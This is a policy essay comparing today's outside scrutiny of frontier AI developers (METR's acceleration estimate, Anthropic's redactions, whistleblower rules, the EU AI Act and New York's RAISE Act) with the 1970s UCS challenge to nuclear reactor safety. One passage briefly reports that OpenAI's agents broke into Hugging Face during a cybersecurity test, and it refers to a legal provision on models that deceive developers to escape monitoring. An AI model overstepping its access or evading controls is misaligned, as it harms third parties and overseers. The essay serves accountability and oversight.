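In August 2026, before either pledge, METR started a separate investigation into how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before.

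Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing that conclusion, but it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains at the start.

The missing evidence matters because METR's result depended a lot on how it analysed the data. Bot Mutiny, a news site, reports that METR's main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. At 1.9, Anthropic's models would have made nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year, while at 1.1 the pace would hardly have changed. An outside statistician would need the redacted evidence to judge which analytical choices deserved the most weight.

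Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said they were made because the information was commercially sensitive and because explaining exactly what had sped up the research would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger.

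The argument that disclosure could give rivals a roadmap is better than any the AEC had for secrecy. Evidence about what makes AI research faster might well help a rival, while a report on swollen fuel rods did not help anyone build a more dangerous reactor. Anthropic also worries that malicious people could use some of its safety information, which seems particularly reasonable when the information concerns biological weapons or hacking.

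But Anthropic would also benefit commercially from many of the same redactions, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so a reader can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss.

Anthropic let METR publish METR's interpretation of the evidence but removed much of the evidence. The AEC did roughly the opposite with the semiscale reports, cutting the interpretation and leaving in the measurements. The AEC's approach was more useful to an outsider like Kendall, who could work with the numbers, while Anthropic's is more useful to someone who trusts METR and wants its opinion.

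Evaluators can also leak information. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models on its account. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A small nonprofit that holds secrets from several rival developers is an obvious target, so a developer has good reason to check the nonprofit's security and keep some material on company computers. The risk of leaks does not justify choosing which employees the evaluators may interview.

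### Employees who speak up

In 1972, UCS got its best evidence from the AEC's own experts, who had doubts about reactor safety. AI developers employ experts with similar doubts about their systems, but company contracts and policies make it risky for those experts to speak out.

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

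OpenAI has since published its internal policy on such complaints. In the 12 January 2026 version of its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company promises to protect anyone who raises a concern in good faith. It also says that staff have the right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called this the most comprehensive public commitment from any frontier developer. When AIWI made its comparison, Anthropic had also published a policy, but xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not.

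A difficult case for the promise came in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

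Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say who is right. The firings may have been an ordinary response to a breach of confidentiality, just as Aerojet may have moved Curtis Haire for reasons other than his testimony. In both cases, though, colleagues could easily conclude that it was safer to say nothing, so an evaluator who hears few complaints from OpenAI's staff should not assume that the staff have few concerns.

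Even if Balesni and Korbak are right, the law would only partly help them. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone with suitable authority inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators or journalists as people they can tell, and it does not cover contractors. Another California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.

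Federal protection for AI whistleblowers is patchy. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to cover people, including contractors, who report dangerous AI security flaws or violations, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. Securities and Exchange Commission rules bar companies from stopping people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. Those rules would help if a company misled investors about safety, but a company can develop a dangerous model without breaking securities law.

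The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further. It covers contractors as well as employees, and protects people who go to the public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. It was due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2026. Rittenhouse worked for an AEC contractor and testified in public. EU law would protect a researcher who did the same today more fully than California law would, but most of the leading developers' staff work in California.

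### Legal risks for outside researchers

UCS took little legal risk by reading unclassified reports. Researchers who test an AI model without an agreement may have to break the company's terms of use, for example by trying to make the model produce forbidden material. The company could close their accounts or, in principle, sue them.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a research safe harbour. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who worked in good faith and reported flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Hundreds of researchers supported the idea in an open letter. A few developers already protected people who reported ordinary security holes, but those protections did not necessarily cover someone testing a model for bias or dangerous advice.

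Developers can fairly object that someone seeking help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher. The proposal's partial answer was that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for people in advance. Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office to exempt this kind of work from the law against bypassing digital locks. In October 2024 the Office acknowledged their concerns but declined to recommend an exemption.

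Critics who don't test models can also face legal trouble. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, the company subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. They included Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was supporting its critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy came to his home during dinner with a subpoena for his private communications with California legislators and former OpenAI employees.

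A company in a lawsuit can legitimately ask who funds its opponent's allies. But a request for messages to former employees could deter the sort of people who helped UCS. The AEC had refused to let UCS's side issue subpoenas, but in 2025 the company could issue them and its critics had to hire lawyers.

### Who pays the evaluators

Kendall and Ford had spent about $200,000 by the end of 1973, or around $1.5 million in 2026 prices. Much of their work required only time and a good collection of documents. None of the money came from the AEC or the reactor industry, so neither could punish them by cutting it off.

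METR comes closest to that among the evaluators. It relies on donations and takes no payment from developers for its assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have let it use their models for free. Its investigation of Anthropic took about half a person-year, if two and a half people spent eleven weeks on it. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take about two person-years. UCS could have afforded either project, at least if someone else had supplied the computers.

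Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI will cover its computing costs. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for the first phase of its evaluations. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or about $200 million a year. That is more than a hundred times what UCS spent altogether, after adjusting for inflation.

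Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not do other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture's arrangement conflicts with that standard. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially. Anthropic thinks public money or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for their work.

Refusing the money has not protected METR from criticism. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others say it isn't truly independent of Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. Shared beliefs could well affect how METR reads ambiguous evidence. But METR has shown independence by saying publicly that Anthropic's February report did not support its own conclusion and that the company's August report understated the acceleration.

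For outside researchers, getting permission to examine AI models is a harder problem than getting funding. Milton Shaw could cut Oak Ridge's research budget, but he could not stop UCS from reading what Oak Ridge had already published. METR could do without Anthropic's free tokens if donors gave it more money, but it can't examine an unreleased Anthropic model unless the company agrees.

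## Where outside findings can bind an AI developer

UCS could make the AEC respond to its objections, though not agree with them. To get the licence it needed to run a reactor, a utility had to show that the plant was safe enough. The evidence went into a public docket, witnesses faced cross-examination, and the commissioners had to explain their final rule. The AEC would probably have preferred to ignore some of UCS's objections, but these procedures made that difficult.

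No AI law offered all of this in December 2026. Even if a researcher showed that a frontier developer's safety claim was weak, the developer could often carry on as before. The European Union had the strongest legal powers but had mostly used them to ask questions.

### The laws in December 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

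In the United States, the main rules come from the states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares California's SB 53 with laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027. California also passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | Evaluations, restrictions and fines |
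| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September 2026; auditors must register from 2029 | Standards for auditors, but no duty to hire one |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
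| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Agreed in September 2026 | Voluntary, so nobody can enforce it |

Congress may still override some of the state laws. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text. President Trump had already ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

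### A licence to contest

New York has the closest equivalent to a reactor licence for AI developers. From January 2027, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), the relevant section of the Act, requires the statement to list the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. The state office that receives the statement can ask for more information, but the section does not let it reject a filing because a model looks dangerous.

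A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus whatever it owes towards the office's costs. The penalty comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue. The office has to hold a hearing before it imposes the penalty, but the hearing would be about whether the company had filed its paperwork.

California's new laws require less. They let companies do business without an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, though an audit can help a company limit its legal liability. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing state-approved auditors inside frontier developers.

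A developer can sell a model in the EU without a licence, but the European Commission can restrict access to it later. A researcher could argue for a restriction, but customers could keep using the model while the Commission decided. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) was in much the same position, since the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) let the Pilgrim reactor start up during the national hearing. UCS never got the AEC to refuse a licence, but licensing was still useful to it, mainly because the AEC had to give objectors a chance to be heard before granting one.

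### Who has to prove what

The AEC would not let a plant operate until its owner had shown reasonable assurance of safety, whereas New York will let a developer release a model as soon as it publishes a report on it. A large developer's report has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved, but nobody has to accept the report before the release. Acting against a misleading report requires a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. She announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

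The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception sensibly protects honest mistakes, but it means that a researcher who proves a claim wrong has supplied only part of what the attorney general would need.

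A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework. In New York, an outside finding would probably have the most effect if it showed such a failure. If a company promises to test every model for some danger and a researcher shows that it skipped a model, the attorney general has a fairly simple case. A researcher who thinks the framework itself is too weak has a much weaker case. UCS had the same problem at Pilgrim, where the licensing board could consider whether the plant met the cooling criteria but not whether the criteria were adequate. Those criteria had at least been written by the AEC, while AI developers write their own frameworks.

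Audits may not help much with this. California's laws define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). An auditor could therefore find that a company follows its framework without deciding whether the framework is good enough. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not "simply grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Under this definition, the company no longer does all of the assessment itself, but it still sets much of the standard it is assessed against.

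AB 1405 has strict rules on independence. Auditors may not have a financial interest that would affect their judgment, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same work at the company within the past year. From 2029, anyone who conducts a covered audit in California must register. Researchers who work only from published documents probably won't need to, but a third-party evaluator that checks a developer's internal controls may have to.

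The EU puts more of the burden on developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the AI Act requires them to have outside experts test very capable models and to monitor the models after release. But in an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the computing power a company used and its test results.

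### What goes on the public record

New York requires developers to publish a lot of information, but they may redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These requirements would help outside researchers judge whether a company redacted information to protect the public or its profits.

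The most useful documents will stay secret, however. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and large ones must also send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Act exempts both kinds of report from New York's public records law. The AEC's internal memos became public because Myron Cherry threatened to sue for them, but the exemption rules out that approach here. From 2028 the state office will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, so a researcher may learn how many happened but not at which company.

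Many incidents may also fall outside the legal definition. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than fifty people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have qualified only under a provision on models that deceive their developers to escape controls or monitoring. That provision requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests designed to bring out such deception. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued either way about whether the incident qualified.

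Since August 2025, the EU has required developers to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training material, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). No public docket records the Commission's questions and the companies' answers. The public knows about the latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic partly because Virkkunen described them to four journalists in Lisbon.

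Virkkunen told them that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, the regulator can learn things from journalists' and researchers' published work that are not in any official report.

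Outsiders can also write to the regulators. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the channels that the Commission's AI Office has opened for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other developers' models. New York will accept incident reports from the public, but its office may choose whether to review them, whereas it must review reports from developers.

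### Questions under oath

None of these laws appears to let a researcher question a developer's witnesses, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices in the United States, can question them itself. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). It had taken no formal action against either company by early November.

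The FTC could find out whether a company misled its customers about safety. But it normally keeps its investigations private, and its own lawyers choose the questions. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that company logs show the AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. An intervenor in a public hearing could have asked which logs he meant, who had read them, and whether the instructions covered what the systems did. The inquiry also covers METR, which could make some people at AI companies more careful about what they tell METR.

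Legislators can ask such questions in public. The Australian parliament held a hearing in October 2026. In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), have signalled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. But a legislative committee usually gives each member only a few minutes with a witness, while the national hearing on emergency cooling lasted 125 days. Milton Shaw could have avoided answering for five minutes. Researchers could still make legislative hearings more useful by preparing precise questions for the members, much as Daniel Ford did for Cherry.

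### A decision with reasons

The EU could eventually produce something like the AEC's opinion. European law requires the Commission to give reasons for its formal decisions, and companies can challenge those decisions in court. If the Commission fined a developer or restricted a model, outsiders would therefore learn which evidence it had accepted.

In late November 2026 the Commission was still gathering information. It had sent its first requests to developers on 24 August and followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic in early November. It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents,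 according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If it doesn't, the Commission may have no decision to make.

New York's office does not have to rule on whether a developer's framework is adequate. A new centre at Binghamton University will help it review the frameworks, and those reviews could be valuable if the state publishes them. If the attorney general sued, a court would give reasons for its decision, but the RAISE Act gives nobody else the right to sue over violations.

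The EU has given outsiders more than this. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities about a breach or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Lawmakers can more easily let people sue over such images, where a court can identify a victim, than over a disputed estimate of catastrophic risk.

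### A temperature and a threshold

When UCS said that 2,300°F was too hot, both sides agreed on what that number measured, and Oak Ridge could test when cladding became brittle. Some parts of the reactor rule were less clear, but critics could dispute its specific limits on temperature and oxidation.

AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger precautions. Under the RAISE Act, each large developer defines its own thresholds and assesses its models against them (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). Two companies could therefore test the same model, get the same results, and disagree about whether it was dangerous. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within thirty days.

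Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, thinks lawmakers first need to decide what an AI audit would measure and against which standards, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His members might benefit if lawmakers took a long time to decide, but he is right about the problem. An auditor who has only the company's definition can't say much about whether that definition is good.

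Safety cases are even harder to check. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it combines test results with judgments about people, procedures and future behaviour. UCS's method still works here, because a critic needs to find only one weak step that the conclusion depends on. The critic's best chance is usually a step that someone can check, such as a claim that the company monitored an internal model on a given day, or that a filter blocks a certain share of a fixed set of dangerous requests.

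### UCS's argument applied to one claim

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. UCS's argument about the computer codes might apply to this claim today. Whether the claim is true matters because faster research leaves less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour in each new model.

UCS objected that nobody had checked the codes against a real accident. A researcher could likewise ask Anthropic to show that somebody has checked its method of estimating the speed-up against a direct measurement. If nobody has, Anthropic has not shown that the true figure is below two. This challenge is weaker than UCS's in one respect, because Anthropic's method has not failed in public as the codes did in the semiscale tests.

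A small error could matter a great deal. Suppose AI makes a share f of research work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is

S = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If AI makes 60 percent of the work five times as fast, the overall speedup, S, is 1.92. If the share is really 65 percent, S is 2.08. These numbers are invented, but an estimate based on asking staff how they spend their time could easily be off by five percentage points. Norman Lauben had a similar worry about the AEC's codes.

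Anthropic could settle much of this by randomly assigning forty research projects of similar size, half to teams with its current AI tools and half to teams without them. Outside judges would decide when each project was finished, without knowing whether the team had used the AI tools. Anthropic would predict the result beforehand, as engineers did for some of the LOFT tests.

If σ describes how much project times vary (the standard deviation of their logarithms) and each group has n projects, the 95 percent range runs from the measured speed-up divided by k to the measured speed-up multiplied by k, where

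k = e^(1.96 × σ × √(2/n))

If σ is 0.5, about two-thirds of projects take between 0.6 and 1.65 times as long as a typical one. With twenty projects in each group, k is then about 1.36. A measured speed-up of 1.4 would have a range of about 1.0 to 1.9, which supports Anthropic's claim. A measured speed-up of 1.97, METR's figure, would have a range of about 1.4 to 2.7, which does not support the claim.

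Anthropic would need about 8,400 projects in each group to tell 1.97 from 2 with this design. No company could run that many, so if the true figure is that close to two, no practical experiment will show whether it is above or below. Anthropic could avoid the problem by promising to act when the top of the range reaches two, rather than when its best estimate does. The AEC did something similar in 1973 when it required cautious assumptions to cover what the codes could not predict.

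The experiment would have other problems. Teams without AI tools might still use code that AI had written earlier, and slowing down twenty projects would cost Anthropic money. Teams might also finish projects faster without improving the models faster, for example because they lacked computing power. Anthropic would have to say beforehand whether its claim was about the speed of projects or the speed of model improvement.

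A researcher could publish this challenge or send it to the AI Office's complaint channel. New York's attorney general could not use the RAISE Act against a statement from August 2026. If a similar complaint concerned a later statement, Anthropic could respond that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Neither regulator would have to order the experiment or explain why it had not.

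### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

AI changes much faster than reactors did. The AEC issued its final rule almost two years after the national hearing opened. The plants ran for decades, so a late rule was still useful, but a developer may replace a model several times in two years. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, called three years "a lifetime in AI" when he criticised a proposal to restrict state laws for that long.

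A ruling on a single model would often come too late. But companies reuse their testing and monitoring methods, just as reactor vendors used the same codes for many plants, so a ruling on whether a method is sound could outlast any single model. Regulators could also issue provisional rules, though the AEC's interim criteria show the risk of doing this before the experts have finished their work.

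Another objection is that AI has no settled science comparable to the physics of heat and water. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, opposed California's audit laws partly because national and international AI standards were still developing. But UCS made its best arguments where reactor science was also unsettled. When nobody understands a system well, it is hard to prove either that it is dangerous or that it is safe, so the result may depend on whether the critics or the maker has the burden of proof. The objection is much stronger against precise numerical limits, because an AI regulator might have to choose a number largely by judgment, whereas the AEC could base its oxidation limit on ring tests.

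AI also has more developers, in more countries, than the four companies that made American reactors. New York's law keeps the number of regulated companies manageable by covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and putting most of the duties on companies with large revenues, wherever they are based. But it does little about models that people have already downloaded and can run themselves.

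International competition is probably the hardest objection to answer. A utility in Illinois did not have to worry that a foreign reactor would take its customers, but an AI developer that waits for a regulator may fall behind a rival abroad. The EU can apply the same rules to everyone who sells in its market, but it can't easily control what a foreign company does in its own laboratory. Virkkunen is pursuing international rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, but neither effort has produced binding rules. Competition is a serious argument against a long halt by one country, but a much weaker one against making a company answer questions or a regulator explain its decisions.

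Strict rules could also keep people from a useful technology. Replacing a reactor with coal could kill far more people than the reactor was likely to kill, and delaying AI could do similar harm, for example by holding back new medicines. The chief economist of CCIA, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

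Regulators can restrict a technology without banning it. The AEC expected its stricter criteria to reduce most reactors' power only slightly. An AI regulator could similarly restrict a model's most dangerous abilities, or limit what agents may do inside the company, and leave the rest in use. This will be harder in fields such as cybersecurity, where a model that can find security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so a regulator may not be able to limit the danger without losing some of the benefit.
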